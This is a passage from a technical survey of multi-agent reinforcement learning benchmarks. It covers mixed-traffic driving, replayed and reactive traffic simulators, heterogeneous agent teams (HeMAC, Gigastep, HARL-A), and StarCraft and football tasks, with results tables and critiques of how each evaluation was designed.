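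Wu and colleagues later added a third level with the same proportions as the chaotic level but twice the traffic density. They trained iPLAN and MAPPO on this level for a million steps with one random seed. On average, 50.6% (±9.3 points) of iPLAN's cars finished without a collision, compared with 18.1% (±4.4) of MAPPO's. iPLAN's cars averaged 19.8 m/s, just below the speed at which the speed reward begins.

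### Results in mild and chaotic traffic

The success rate is the percentage of controlled cars that reach the end of the episode without a collision. Wu and colleagues averaged it over 64 episodes and gave 95% confidence intervals. The table includes iPLAN's two partial versions, iPLAN-BM (driving style only) and iPLAN-GAT (current reactions only).

| Method | Success in mild traffic (%) | Success in chaotic traffic (%) | Average speed, mild (m/s) | Average speed, chaotic (m/s) |
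|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 67.5 ± 6.3 | 19.7 ± 3.7 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| MAPPO | 32.8 ± 5.2 | 16.3 ± 3.8 | 27.9 | 29.5 |
| IPPO | 49.1 ± 7.4 | 42.5 ± 7.1 | 22.6 | 22.3 |
| iPLAN-BM | 45.6 ± 6.3 | 35.3 ± 5.7 | 22.6 | 21.7 |
| iPLAN-GAT | 68.4 ± 6.6 | 61.9 ± 6.4 | 22.1 | 20.9 |
| iPLAN | 68.4 ± 5.9 | 67.8 ± 5.9 | 22.9 | 21.6 |

QMIX lost 48 points between the two mixes and MAPPO lost 17. IPPO lost 7, less than the combined uncertainty of about 10 points, and iPLAN hardly changed. The chaotic mix clearly affected the two centralised methods and had a smaller effect on iPLAN-BM, but it had no measurable effect on the others.

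The partial versions show where iPLAN's advantage comes from. iPLAN-GAT, which beat IPPO by 19 points in both mixes, adds a module that learns to predict where nearby vehicles will be over the next five steps, which is useful in any traffic. Adding the estimate of driving style to iPLAN-GAT made no difference in mild traffic and raised success by 6 points in chaotic traffic. Wu and colleagues conclude that cars clearly need this estimate in chaotic traffic, but the 6-point gain is within the uncertainty of about 9 points. Adding only the style estimate to IPPO did not improve its results in either mix.

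The comparison of rewards also depends on when training stops. In a separate run of the chaotic task with three seeds, IPPO had a higher average reward than iPLAN after 500,000 training steps (54.0 against 50.6), but iPLAN led after 1.45 million steps (53.5 against 49.5). Wu and colleagues found both differences statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.01).

### Why QMIX and MAPPO did badly

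As in the navigation task, Wu and colleagues blame a lack of consensus among the agents. They add that varied traffic disrupts how QMIX divides credit among them. A lack of consensus among the learners can't explain much here, since most of a learned car's neighbours are scripted. The scripted drivers might still disrupt centralised training in other ways, for example by adding 50 vehicles to the global state it uses.

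The three entries in the table with average speeds above 27 m/s also have the three lowest success rates. MAPPO drove fast and did badly in both mixes, so its main problem was already present in mild traffic. QMIX drove at 21 m/s in mild traffic but at 27 m/s in chaotic traffic. Its success rate may have collapsed because it learned to drive more riskily, rather than because it misjudged what other drivers would do.

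This may be partly because QMIX and MAPPO trained on the cars' summed reward, while IPPO and iPLAN did not. A car that crashes loses its own future rewards, but in the sum, the other four cars' rewards partly hide the loss. This may help explain why MAPPO did worse than IPPO in both mixes. It cannot by itself explain QMIX's fall, because QMIX also trained on a summed reward in mild traffic and succeeded 67.5% of the time there. Training IPPO on the summed reward would have separated the effect of the reward from that of centralised training, but Wu and colleagues do not report such a test.

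Chance differences between training runs also matter. When Wu and colleagues trained QMIX again in chaotic traffic, with one seed and 1.2 million steps, its success rate was 38.1% (±8.4), compared with 19.7% before, and its average speed was 23.5 m/s. The gap between the two success rates is much larger than either interval suggests. The new average reward of 54.3 also looks too high for an average survival time of 46 steps, since a car can earn at most 1 point per step after rescaling.

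In the same experiment, Wu and colleagues added iPLAN's inference modules to both centralised methods. QMIX's success rate rose to 54.4%, but MAPPO's stayed low at 23.8%, compared with 26.9% without the modules. MAPPO still drove at 29.9 m/s despite having more information about the other drivers, so a lack of such information probably did not cause its low success rate.

### Testing among drivers absent from training

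iPLAN had similar success rates in mild and chaotic traffic, but Wu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each and report no test of either policy in the other kind of traffic. The results show that the method can learn in either mix, but not that a policy can cope when the mix changes.

Even testing across the two mixes would introduce no new type of driver, because both contain all three. Random starting positions and proportions give a learner new situations in every episode, but the drivers always follow the same three sets of settings. Wu and colleagues criticise earlier methods for assuming that agents keep meeting the same opponents, and their caveat about unfamiliar strategies applies to this task too. A direct test would leave Aggressive drivers out of training and include them in evaluation.

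In *Robustness and Adaptability of Reinforcement Learning based Cooperative Autonomous Driving*, Valiente, Toghi and colleagues (2022) trained four learned cars to help another vehicle join or leave a motorway. The cars drove among 18 scripted drivers who were all conservative, all moderate, all aggressive or an equal mix. Two road layouts and four driver populations made eight training conditions, and they tested the policies from each condition in all eight. Their error score gave two thirds of the weight to crashes and one third to lost distance.

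Policies did best in the conditions they had trained in. They did worst when trained among conservative drivers and tested among aggressive ones. Valiente and colleagues think this is because the learned cars come to rely on conservative drivers making room for a merging car, which aggressive drivers don't do. Training among moderate or mixed drivers transferred best. The choice of training population therefore had a large effect on how well a policy handled a new population, an effect the iPLAN results cannot show.

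The scripted drivers in this test all used the Intelligent Driver Model and MOBIL, so the unfamiliar ones followed the same rules with new settings. The learned cars had a safety check that replaced actions likely to cause an immediate collision, so their crash rates reflect the policy and the check together.

Labels such as "aggressive" mean different things in different benchmarks. By the published figures, at 25 m/s, Valiente and colleagues' moderate driver has a desired distance of 2 + 1 × 25 = 27 metres, and their conservative driver has one of 81 metres. Wu and colleagues' Aggressive driver has a desired distance of 30.5 metres, which is longer than that of the moderate driver. A claim that a policy copes with aggressive drivers is therefore hard to interpret without the settings.

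### Replayed traffic cannot react

The main alternative to scripted drivers is to record real road users and replay their movements. Many simulators use the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains nine-second recordings of traffic made by cars with sensors. A replayed vehicle's position depends only on the time since the recording began, so the controlled car cannot affect it. In the formula for fixed co-players, the replayed vehicle's policy is π(b | t) rather than π(b | s).

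Suppose one car follows another at 25 m/s in a recording, with 30 metres of clear road between them. A learned car replaces the leader and brakes gently, at 2 m/s², until it reaches 20 m/s. The replayed follower continues at 25 m/s and hits the learned car after 7.25 seconds. A real driver would almost certainly have slowed down. If this happens in a test, the simulator counts a collision that the learned car would not have had on a real road. If it happens in training, the learned car is penalised for the collision and learns not to slow down.

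Replay can also make driving too easy. If an oncoming driver in the recording stopped to let the original car turn, the replayed vehicle stops again, even if the learned car approaches much too fast. A reckless turn may then count as a success. A policy that works well in replayed traffic may therefore work poorly on roads where other people respond to the car.

In *Nocturne*, Vinitsky, Lichtlé and colleagues (2022) used copies of one learned policy to control up to 20 moving vehicles in each scene and replayed the recorded movements of the rest. The limit of 20 came from their learning software, not from the benchmark. Each controlled vehicle had eight seconds to reach the place where its recorded driver finished, at about the same speed and heading.

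| What drives the vehicles | Reached the goal (%) | Collided (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of the human drivers | 100 | 4.9 |
| Policy trained by reinforcement learning | 71.7 | 20.3 |
| Policy trained to imitate the recordings | 25.3 | 38.2 |

The table counts collisions with other vehicles and with the edge of the road. Even exact replay of the human drivers produces a collision rate of 4.9%. Errors in the data are the more likely cause, since every vehicle is in the same traffic as in the recording and so cannot be failing to react to it. Vinitsky and colleagues found that about 3% of vehicles had recorded paths that crossed a road edge marked as impassable, and that 2% started in a collision. They replayed or removed these vehicles instead of letting the learned policy control them. A small collision rate in a simulator based on recordings may therefore partly reflect faults in the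 data rather than bad driving.

The recording car's limited view causes further problems. Vehicles vanish when something hides them from its sensors and may reappear later. To avoid cars suddenly appearing in a learner's path, Nocturne includes only vehicles visible at the start. Some goals also look strange, such as stopping in the middle of a motorway, because the queue that made the driver stop is missing from the recording.

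Recordings make it easy to keep some human drivers out of training. Vinitsky and colleagues tested their policies on 200 scenes from outside the training set. Policies trained on few scenes did better on their training scenes than on new ones, but the gap disappeared with 10,000 training scenes, so the learned policy had not simply memorised when each recorded vehicle would move. This is evidence that the policies generalise to new recordings from the same source, but not to drivers who respond to them. They also filled scenes with vehicles from two training runs, half from each, and found no sign of incompatible conventions at that level of skill.

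### Adding reactions to recorded traffic

*Waymax* (Fu, Gulino and colleagues, 2023), a simulator that also uses Waymo's data, offers a compromise as an alternative to plain replay. Its rule-based vehicles follow their recorded paths but use the Intelligent Driver Model to accelerate and brake. The follower in the example above would slow down behind the learned car, but it could not swerve or choose another lane because its path is fixed.

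When the other vehicles follow rules, there is again a risk that a learner will exploit those rules. Fu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can overfit to simulated agents, so that a policy learns to do well with those agents in ways that may not work with others. Waymax therefore also lets researchers control the other vehicles with learned models, which are frozen agents once trained.

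*nuPlan-R* (2025) replaces the rule-based drivers of nuPlan, an earlier driving benchmark, with learned ones. These drivers are controlled by a diffusion model, a network that generates movements by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. In its experiments, they behaved more realistically and diversely than drivers based on the Intelligent Driver Model.

However, realistic movement does not guarantee realistic reactions. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) compares replayed traffic with several learned traffic models when the tested car departs from its recorded path. Replayed traffic often collided with the car, and all the learned models did so far less often. But the learned model MTR collided with the car less often than CTG, even though it matched the recordings less closely. Models trained by imitation also collided much more often when the car departed from its recorded path than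 when it followed it, because their training recordings contained no such departures.

Some recent benchmarks nevertheless test with replayed traffic. *DriveE2E* (2025) does so because the movements are real and every method faces exactly the same traffic, and it warns that reactive models may be unstable or unrealistic. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) treats reactive traffic as essential for training but tests with replay, because results with reactive traffic would depend on the accuracy of the model controlling the other vehicles as well as on how well the tested car drives.

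Replay removes that source of error but introduces a bias towards policies that imitate the recorded driver. The surrounding traffic fits that driver's path and timing, so a car that drives differently but just as safely is more likely to have collisions that other drivers would have avoided. Replay is therefore least informative about situations in which drivers have to adjust to one another.

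## The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge: agents with different abilities

Agents in the Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge (HeMAC) have different abilities, unlike the controlled agents in the navigation task, which differ in size and acceleration but can all do the same things. A HeMAC Observer can spot a distant target but can't reach it, while a Quadcopter can reach the target but often can't see it. In *The Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Challenge*, Dansereau, Lopez Yepez and colleagues (2025) argue that earlier cooperative benchmarks either were too simple or gave all agents much the same observations and actions. The learning method controls the whole team, so HeMAC alone doesn't mix learned agents with agents of fixed behaviour. Its results still help to separate the effects of different abilities from those of unfamiliar co-players.

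### Three types of agent

A HeMAC team searches a random two-dimensional map for moving targets.

| Type | How it moves | What it senses | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | In any horizontal direction, at low altitude | All directions, at short range | Reaches targets |
| Observer | Steers like an aeroplane, higher and faster | A limited forward angle, at longer range | Spots targets and reports them to Quadcopters |
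| Provisioner | Along a road network | Its own limited field of view | Recharges Quadcopters and collects targets |

Agents also receive information related to their abilities, such as messages, battery level or remaining carrying capacity. Observations and actions therefore differ in content and length between agent types. In the finer classification by Hu and colleagues, Quadcopters and Observers differ in what they observe, how their own state changes and how they affect the environment. Their objectives also differ partly, because some penalties apply to only one type.

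The whole team gains 10 points when a Quadcopter reaches a target. A Quadcopter that hits an obstacle loses 20 points, as does an Observer that strays too far from the map. The benchmark has 11 scenarios in three challenges.

| Challenge | Smallest team | Largest team | Main features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Fleet | 1 Quadcopter, 1 Observer | 5 Quadcopters, 2 Observers | One target at a time |
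| Fleet | 3 Quadcopters, 1 Observer | 20 Quadcopters, 5 Observers | Several targets, buildings to avoid, limited batteries; Observers can report only when near a building |
| Complex Fleet | 3 Quadcopters, 1 Observer, 1 Provisioner | 20 Quadcopters, 3 Observers, 5 Provisioners | Adds roads; Quadcopters must bring targets back one at a time, for 25 extra points each |

The targets are the only moving objects outside the team's control. LeRoy and Kolb, who used HeMAC to test unfamiliar teammates, describe them as moving randomly and bouncing off the walls. Like the random agent in the navigation task, the targets don't react to the team, so a Quadcopter cannot drive one towards a teammate. But the team is looking for them, so tracking them is worthwhile.

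### Results as the challenges get harder

Dansereau and colleagues trained IPPO, MAPPO and QMIX for a million steps on the easiest scenario of each challenge, with ten runs per experiment. They compared the results with those of a scripted team, in which Observers circle the map near buildings, Quadcopters fly to reported positions while avoiding obstacles, and Provisioners drive randomly between junctions and recharge Quadcopters that need it.

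In Simple Fleet, IPPO and MAPPO clearly beat the scripted team. In Fleet, neither did significantly better. In Complex Fleet, IPPO still had no significant advantage over the scripted team, and MAPPO scored lower than both. QMIX had the worst results overall and did badly even in Simple Fleet.

Dansereau and colleagues conclude that the methods struggle as complexity and heterogeneity increase, but the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Fleet has the same two types of agent as Simple Fleet but adds buildings, batteries, more targets and, in the scenarios tested, two more Quadcopters. Complex Fleet adds a new type of agent, but also roads and deliveries. Introducing these features one at a time would show how much of the decline in performance comes from differences between the agents.

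The training settings may also have favoured the scripted team. Dansereau and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward of 25 that is 50 steps away counts for only 0.13. The learners therefore had little incentive to recharge early or to send a Provisioner where it would be useful later. Discounting does not affect the scripted agents, which follow fixed rules.

QMIX also requires all agents to have observations and actions of the same length, so Dansereau and colleagues padded the shorter ones with placeholder values. They warn that padding can slow learning, which may explain part of QMIX's poor performance. MAPPO did worse than IPPO in Complex Fleet even though its critic had access to the full state, which includes every agent's last action and the road network. The critic may have needed more than a million steps to learn to use so much information.

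### When different bodies need different policies

A shared network gives all agents the same policy, so it fails if two agents need to act differently but nothing in their inputs distinguishes them. Bettini and colleagues constructed such a case with two robots of different sizes joined by a rigid bar. The robots had to pass through a wall with one large and one small gap, and their observations did not include their sizes. The pair never got through with a shared network, but with separate networks each robot learned to use the gap that fitted it.

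The usual remedy of adding an identifying label to each agent's observation removes this obstacle in principle, as Terry, Grammel and colleagues (2020), in *Parameter Sharing For Heterogeneous Agents in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved. If agent *i* has the policy πᵢ, the shared policy can be defined as

$$\pi\big((o,i),a\big)=\pi_i(o,a),$$

where *o* is the original observation and *a* the action. The label *i* selects the right policy, and padding deals with observations and actions of different lengths. The proof shows that one policy can represent all the individual ones, but not that a network of a given size will learn them easily.

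A shared network can sometimes tell agents apart without a label, because their bodies affect what they observe. In another example from Bettini and colleagues, a heavy and a light robot earn a reward for the higher of their two speeds, minus a penalty for energy use. The best plan is for only the light robot to move. A shared network at first makes both push equally hard, but the light one gains speed faster, after which the network can distinguish them by velocity. However, adding noise to the observations sometimes made the network confuse the two robots and move the heavy one. In a related task, where two robots carried an unevenly loaded bar through a gap, moderate noise during training reduced the shared network's success rate to below 40%, while separate networks still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

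A label also carries no information about a robot that was absent from training. *CASH* (2025) addresses this by giving a shared policy each robot's capabilities, such as speed and payload. A second network, a hypernetwork, uses them to adapt the policy to the robot. In the experiments, this design outperformed the alternatives with new robots and new team compositions, and had 60% to 80% fewer parameters to learn. This shows generalisation to new bodies rather than new behaviour, because the same shared policy still controls the whole team.

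Agents with identical bodies may also need to behave differently, depending on how the task combines their efforts. Amir, Bettini and Prorok (2025), in *When Is Diversity Rewarded in Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning?*, define the *heterogeneity gain* as the best reward available to agents that may specialise minus the best available to agents that must all divide their effort in the same way:

$$\Delta R = R_{\text{het}} - R_{\text{hom}}.$$

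Suppose two agents each have one unit of effort to divide between two tasks. Each task's score is the larger of the two efforts, and the team's reward is the lower of the two scores. If each agent specialises in a different task, the reward is 1. If both must divide their effort in the same way, the most they can earn is 0.5, by splitting it evenly, so the gain from specialising is 0.5. If each task's score were instead the average of the two efforts, either approach could earn 0.5 and the gain would be zero. Amir and colleagues prove more generally that specialising cannot help if spreading effort evenly among the agents never lowers a task's score.

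In HeMAC, one Quadcopter is enough to reach a target, so two should usually chase different targets. They may not need separate networks to do so, because they are in different places and observe different things. Amir and colleagues found that, in a similar task with several goals, separate networks lost their advantage as agents with a shared network became able to sense more of one another.

Dansereau and colleagues also tested IPPO with a shared network for each type of agent and found no improvement over separate networks. Since only agents with the same body shared a network, this result does not show whether a Quadcopter and an Observer need separate ones. Training the whole team with a single padded network that receives each agent's type could test this.

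### Measuring how far policies differ

Two agents with separate networks may still have learned the same behaviour, so counting networks is a poor measure of diversity. Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, compare the policies' outputs instead. They collect a set *B* of observations while the team performs the task, give each observation to every agent's policy and measure how much the resulting action distributions differ. The distance between agents *i* and *j* is

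$$d(i,j)=\frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{o\in B} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big).$$

W₂ is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For two normal distributions with the same spread, it equals the distance between their means. System Neural Diversity (SND) is the average distance over all pairs of the *n* agents:

$$\text{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(i,j).$$

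Suppose three Quadcopters receive the same observation. Two choose an average velocity of 0.6 to the east and the third chooses 0.6 to the west, all with the same spread. The three pairwise distances are 0, 1.2 and 1.2, so SND for this observation is 0.8. Adding a fourth Quadcopter that behaves like the first two lowers SND to 0.6, because more of the team is redundant.

Bettini and colleagues found the same effect in a task where half the team had to reach one goal and the other half had to reach a different one. SND was 1.49 with two agents, 0.98 with four and 0.81 with eight. It was close to zero when four agents all had the same goal.

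A high SND does not mean the team performs well. In the task with two robots and two gaps, SND fell during training while performance improved, because the robots needed to behave differently only to line up with their gaps. SND can also be misleading when agents specialise, because it tests each policy on the other agents' observations, which may be unlike any it was trained on.

SND requires all agents to have the same kinds of observation and action, so it could compare two Quadcopters in HeMAC but not a Quadcopter with a Provisioner. Hu and colleagues apply a similar distance to other properties, such as how an agent's state changes or what it observes, so that researchers can measure differences between agents' bodies as well as their policies.

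Yu and colleagues' Hanabi results suggest that the most useful distance for tests with unfamiliar teammates may be the one between the training and test partners.

### Gigastep: different abilities in teams of different sizes

*Gigastep* (Lechner, Yin and colleagues) sets two teams of flying agents against each other in three dimensions, in tasks such as tagging opponents. All agents can turn, accelerate and climb, but they differ in degree. Some have more health, more speed or a longer range than the default type, and some have all three advantages. Custom scenarios can define further types.

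In the multi-agent PPO experiments, the agents in a team share one network. Each agent's observation includes its type, so the network can learn a different policy for each type, as in Terry and colleagues' proof.

The unequal matches include 10 agents against 3 in mixed teams, and 20 against 5 in teams labelled "identical", which seems to mean that teammates are alike, not that the two teams are. In a smaller "identical" scenario, five default agents face three with every ability increased. Lechner and colleagues gave each team its own network and played saved versions of the two networks against each other. The scales of their win-rate charts end at about 40% for the team of 10 and 35% for the team of 20, so the larger team won fewer than half its matches, even against early versions of its opponent. This suggests that stronger agents can make up for smaller numbers. But team size and abilities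 change together, so the results don't show how much each matters.

Gigastep also has a pool of fixed opponents, which includes hand-written teams and frozen policies saved at different stages of self-play. One hand-written team flies in circles. It beats a team that moves at random, whose members eventually crash into the edge of the world. Learned policies lost about 80% of their matches against the hand-written teams at the start of training but won nearly all of them later. In a second experiment, Lechner and colleagues tested agents trained by evolutionary methods, which improve policies by trial and selection, against the pool. The pool's opponents can be unfamiliar to the agents under test, but each team had five identical agents, so the experiment tested unfamiliar behaviour without physical differences between agents.

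### HARL-A: a walking robot against a wheeled one

*HARL-A* (Peterson, Allred and colleagues, 2025) uses a detailed physics simulator to train robots with very different bodies to compete. The two main robots are the four-legged Anymal C and the Leatherback, a fast wheeled rover. In Sumo, each team has one of each and tries to push its opponents out of a ring. In Soccer, one Anymal plays against one Leatherback. A third task sets small tanks against a drone.

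Training for Sumo has three stages. The Anymal first learns to walk, then each robot learns to push a block out of the ring, and finally the teams face each other. Each team has its own critic. In a zero-sum contest, the two teams' rewards cancel out, so a critic that learned from both would tend to predict zero whichever team was winning.

Peterson and colleagues measured progress by playing saved policies against a fixed baseline, the initial policy, in 1,000 parallel matches. Win rates rose in all three tasks, whether agents trained against learning opponents or a fixed policy. The researchers say both groups of agents learned to exploit the baseline's weaknesses. As in Garrido-Merchán's zero-sum game, such gains may not carry over to other opponents. Peterson and colleagues say their evaluation lacks measures such as cross-play and robustness to new opponents.

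The robots also developed different tactics in Sumo. The Leatherback went for the opposing Anymal's legs, while the Anymal used its limbs to drag the opposing Leatherback out of the ring. Peterson and colleagues suggest that physical differences alone are enough to produce a division of labour. Some of the difference in tactics was unavoidable because the Leatherback is a rover and has no limbs. Agents with separate networks can also develop different roles when their bodies are identical, so testing the claim would require a comparison with teams of two Anymals or two Leatherbacks.

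### Different bodies and an unfamiliar teammate

HeMAC's original experiments, Gigastep's matches between mixed teams and HARL-A's evaluation all vary the agents' bodies, but not how familiar the agents are with their co-players. HeMAC's agents learn together, Gigastep's mixed teams play opponents from the same training run, and HARL-A's baseline is the policy that training started from.

LeRoy and Kolb varied both, using HeMAC with two Quadcopters and two Observers. They compared IPPO with their rotating-teammates method, which randomly gives each agent one of three policies learned by different algorithms in each training episode. In each test episode, the frozen DDQN policy replaced one randomly chosen agent. The table gives average rewards and standard deviations.

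| Method | With the usual team | With one unfamiliar agent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, one network per type | −4.2 ± 24.7 | 6.0 ± 35.9 |
| IPPO | 125.1 ± 141.6 | 129.4 ± 153.7 |
| Rotating teammates | 153.4 ± 157.4 | 174.5 ± 180.3 |

The shared networks may have failed because they trained badly. LeRoy and Kolb attribute the failure partly to agents becoming too dependent on teammates that mirror them, but the shared networks also failed with their usual team, so unfamiliar teammates cannot be the main problem. The task also doesn't seem to require a different policy for each Quadcopter, since all Quadcopters in Dansereau and colleagues' scripted team follow the same rules, and that team did about as well as IPPO in Fleet.

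IPPO's reward did not fall with the unfamiliar agent, and LeRoy and Kolb conclude that IPPO generalises about as well as the more complex method. They consider the 45-point difference between the methods insignificant because the standard deviations are large and overlap. However, standard deviations measure how much rewards vary, not how precisely the averages are known. If they measure variation between episodes, a difference of 45 points would be significant at the 5% level with about 106 independent episodes per method. LeRoy and Kolb do not report how many they ran. Even a significant difference might apply only to these particular trained policies, so the comparison would also need several training runs per method.

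The test also lacks a control for how much the replaced agent matters. Three of the four agents in each episode were still familiar, and the remaining Quadcopter or Observer may have been able to do most of the replaced agent's work. Replacing the same agent with one that does nothing would test this. If IPPO still averaged about 129, its score with the DDQN agent would be little evidence that it can coordinate with an unfamiliar teammate.

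## StarCraft and MARL-BattleGrounds: scripted opponents and levels of difficulty

The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) sets a team of learned agents against an army that follows a script. SMAC uses only the small battles from StarCraft II, a commercial war game. Each agent commands one unit, such as a soldier or a vehicle. The uncontrolled agents are now opponents, so a task can become harder through a stronger opponent, a different map or a worse starting position. MARL-BattleGrounds, a benchmark from October 2026, varies all three.

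### How battles became easy, hard or super-hard

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) contains 14 battles, each with a fixed map, two armies and starting positions that never change. The learned agents see other units up to a distance of 9 and can shoot up to a distance of 6. They share a reward for damage, kills and victory, and the main score is the percentage of battles they win. The game's built-in AI, a set of hand-written rules, commands the enemy army and orders it to attack at the start.

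SMAC sets the strength of the built-in AI to level 7, "very difficult", in every battle. Samvelyan and colleagues labelled the battles easy, hard or super-hard according to how well several learning methods did in them after training, so the labels do not describe the strength of the built-in AI. The table gives win rates (%) in seven of the battles. IQL is independent Q-learning, and the last column is for a simple scripted team whose units all attack the nearest enemy until it dies.

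| Label | Learned team | Scripted enemy | QMIX | IQL | Simple script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 2 Stalkers | 1 Spine Crawler | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Easy | 3 Stalkers, 5 Zealots | The same | 97 | 10 | 42 |
| Easy | 10 Marines | 11 Marines | 97 | 34 | 12 |
| Hard | 5 Marines | 6 Marines | 70 | 49 | 0 |
| Hard | 20 Zerglings, 4 Banelings | The same | 85 | 99 | 43 |
| Super-hard | 27 Marines | 30 Marines | 49 | 0 | 0 |
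| Super-hard | 6 Zealots | 24 Zerglings | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The difficulty labels mostly match the results of QMIX, which won more than 95% of the time in each of the five easy battles. They match other methods' results less well. IQL won 99% of the time in one hard battle but only 10% in an easy one, and the simple script never won against the single Spine Crawler.

A battle's difficulty label may have little to do with the opponent. The enemy has 10% more Marines in the battle of 10 against 11, and 11% more in the battle of 27 against 30. It follows the same rules in both, but QMIX wins 97% of the time in the first and 49% in the second. The second is probably harder because QMIX has to coordinate 27 agents instead of 10.

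It is unclear whether another strength setting would change much. Samvelyan and colleagues write that the setting does significantly affect how the built-in AI manages its units, but the "however" in their sentence makes sense only if a "not" is missing.

A difficulty label based on results goes out of date when methods improve. Hawili, Altmann and colleagues (2026) report in *MARL-BattleGrounds* that by 2021 the best published win rates on most of the popular SMAC maps were close to 100%. Researchers still use the labels. For example, Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report in *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* that their method improves on others, especially in the hard and super-hard battles.

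### Winning without observations

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) tested whether SMAC's agents need to respond to the enemy. They trained versions of MAPPO and QMIX whose policies received only the agent's number and the current time step. Such an *open-loop* policy can learn what to do at step 20 but can't react when an enemy comes close. The agents still had some information about enemies, because the game ruled out attacks on those beyond shooting range.

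In at least four battles, open-loop MAPPO won about as often as ordinary MAPPO. Ellis and colleagues then tried open-loop QMIX on the battles that open-loop MAPPO had not mastered. That left only four battles in which neither open-loop method learned a good policy, three labelled super-hard and one labelled hard (5 Marines against 6). But open-loop QMIX did well in the other two super-hard battles, including 27 Marines against 30, so a battle could be very hard to learn without requiring agents to watch what the enemy did.

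This may seem odd, since a scripted enemy does react to the agents. Let s be the state of the battle, a the combined actions of the learned team, g the enemy's script and f the rules of the game. If neither the script nor the game involves chance, then

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t,\, a_t,\, g(s_t)\big).$$

Every episode starts from the same state, so if the game is deterministic, the team's past actions determine everything that has happened, including the scripted enemy's reactions. The team can then choose its whole sequence of actions in advance and gains nothing from observing the enemy. SMAC is not perfectly deterministic, but Ellis and colleagues' results suggest that many of its battles are close to it.

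### Random armies and starting positions

SMACv2, the revised benchmark, draws new armies and starting positions for every episode. It has 15 scenarios, five for each of StarCraft's three races. Each race has two common unit types, which appear with a probability of 45% each, and a special type, which appears with a probability of 10%. Ellis and colleagues kept the special types rare because one is a machine so powerful that battles would depend on who used it best, another is a healer that cannot attack, and the third is a suicide bomber. In battles with many suicide bombers, agents learn to hide in the corners in case the enemy's bombers blow themselves up.

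SMACv2 has two kinds of starting position. In the first, the learned agents appear at random places on one side of the map and the enemies at the mirror-image places on the other. In the second, the agents start in the centre with enemies along the four diagonals. SMACv2 also gives most unit types their true sight and attack ranges from the game, whereas SMAC used the same ranges for all units.

Ellis and colleagues trained each method for 10 million steps with three random seeds. The open-loop policy failed in every scenario. The ordinary methods won roughly half their battles against armies of equal size but very few when outnumbered, especially at 20 against 23. When the researchers removed the random starting positions, MAPPO's win rate rose to nearly 100%. Using only one type of unit also made the battles easier, while the change in ranges had little effect.

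Ellis and colleagues say that SMACv2 requires agents to generalise to unseen settings. These settings are new in a limited sense, because training and test settings are drawn from the same distribution. Five units drawn from three types can form at most 21 armies, and agents will meet nearly all of them in training, so most of the novelty must come from the starting positions, which vary continuously.

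The enemy units follow a fixed script. Ellis and colleagues noticed that these units tend to chase the learned agents, so the agents can lure them out of position. A team that relies on this might win from any starting position and still lose to an opponent that doesn't give chase.

Another variant of SMACv2 restricts what agents can see. Only the first agent to see an enemy is sure of seeing it again, so its teammates have to infer from its behaviour which enemies are there. Teams of six against five came close to solving some scenarios with normal sight but struggled under this restriction. The opponent is again the same, and the added difficulty comes from cooperation among the learners. All allied units in SMAC and SMACv2 are learners, although later work on N-agent ad hoc teamwork gives them unfamiliar allies.

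### A football opponent with adjustable strength

In *Google Research Football*, Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues (2019) set difficulty through the opponent. The simulated matches have 11 players on each side, and a rule-based bot controls the opposing team. A number between 0 and 1 sets how quickly the bot reacts and makes decisions, with suggested values of 0.05 for easy, 0.6 for medium and 0.95 for hard. The players' abilities are the same at every level, and both teams have the same set of players.

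A fall in results from medium to hard therefore has a clear cause. The comparison is cleaner than in Heterogeneous Highway, where changing the mix of drivers also made the traffic faster. Two of the three methods that Kurach and colleagues tested beat the medium bot after 500 million training steps. To beat the hard bot, agents needed that much training and an extra reward for moving the ball towards the opponent's goal.

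The difficulty setting changes the bot's speed but not its rules, so a weakness in its tactics may exist at all three levels. A policy that beats the hard bot may not have learned to play against different tactics.

By default the learner controls only one player at a time, and a second, simpler script moves its teammates. A standard match has one learned agent and 21 scripted players. Kurach and colleagues first let the learner switch to another player while defending, but removed this action because trained policies used it to hand players back to the script.

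### Why a single fixed opponent misleads

Kurach and colleagues also replaced the bot with a frozen agent. They trained agent A against the bot, froze A, and then trained agent B against it.

| Match | Average goal difference |
|---|---|
| A against the bot | +4.25 |
| B against frozen A | +11.93 |
| B against the bot | −0.27 |

B narrowly lost to the bot, even though it easily beat an agent that had defeated the bot by four goals. Skill at football is therefore not a single quantity. Kurach and colleagues explain that agents trained against a fixed opponent tend to exploit that opponent's weaknesses.

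In rock, paper, scissors, a policy that does best against one fixed opponent can lose badly to another. Suppose an opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, and that a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. Always playing paper earns an average of 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 per game, the most any policy can earn against this opponent, but it loses every game to someone who always plays scissors. Choosing all three equally often earns an average of 0 against anyone. A learner that trains only with the first opponent gives up that guaranteed average for a higher score against that opponent.

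Learned StarCraft teams also exploit the habits of scripts. Michalski (2023) describes two examples from *SMAClite*, a lightweight imitation of SMAC. In one battle, the scripted enemy attacked healers first, so the learned team kept its healer at a safe distance until all the enemy Marines were dead. In another, the enemy's suicide bombers ran straight at the learned team, which sent a few units ahead to absorb the explosions and held back the rest. These tactics work against the scripts, but an enemy that chose its targets differently or delayed its attack could defeat them.

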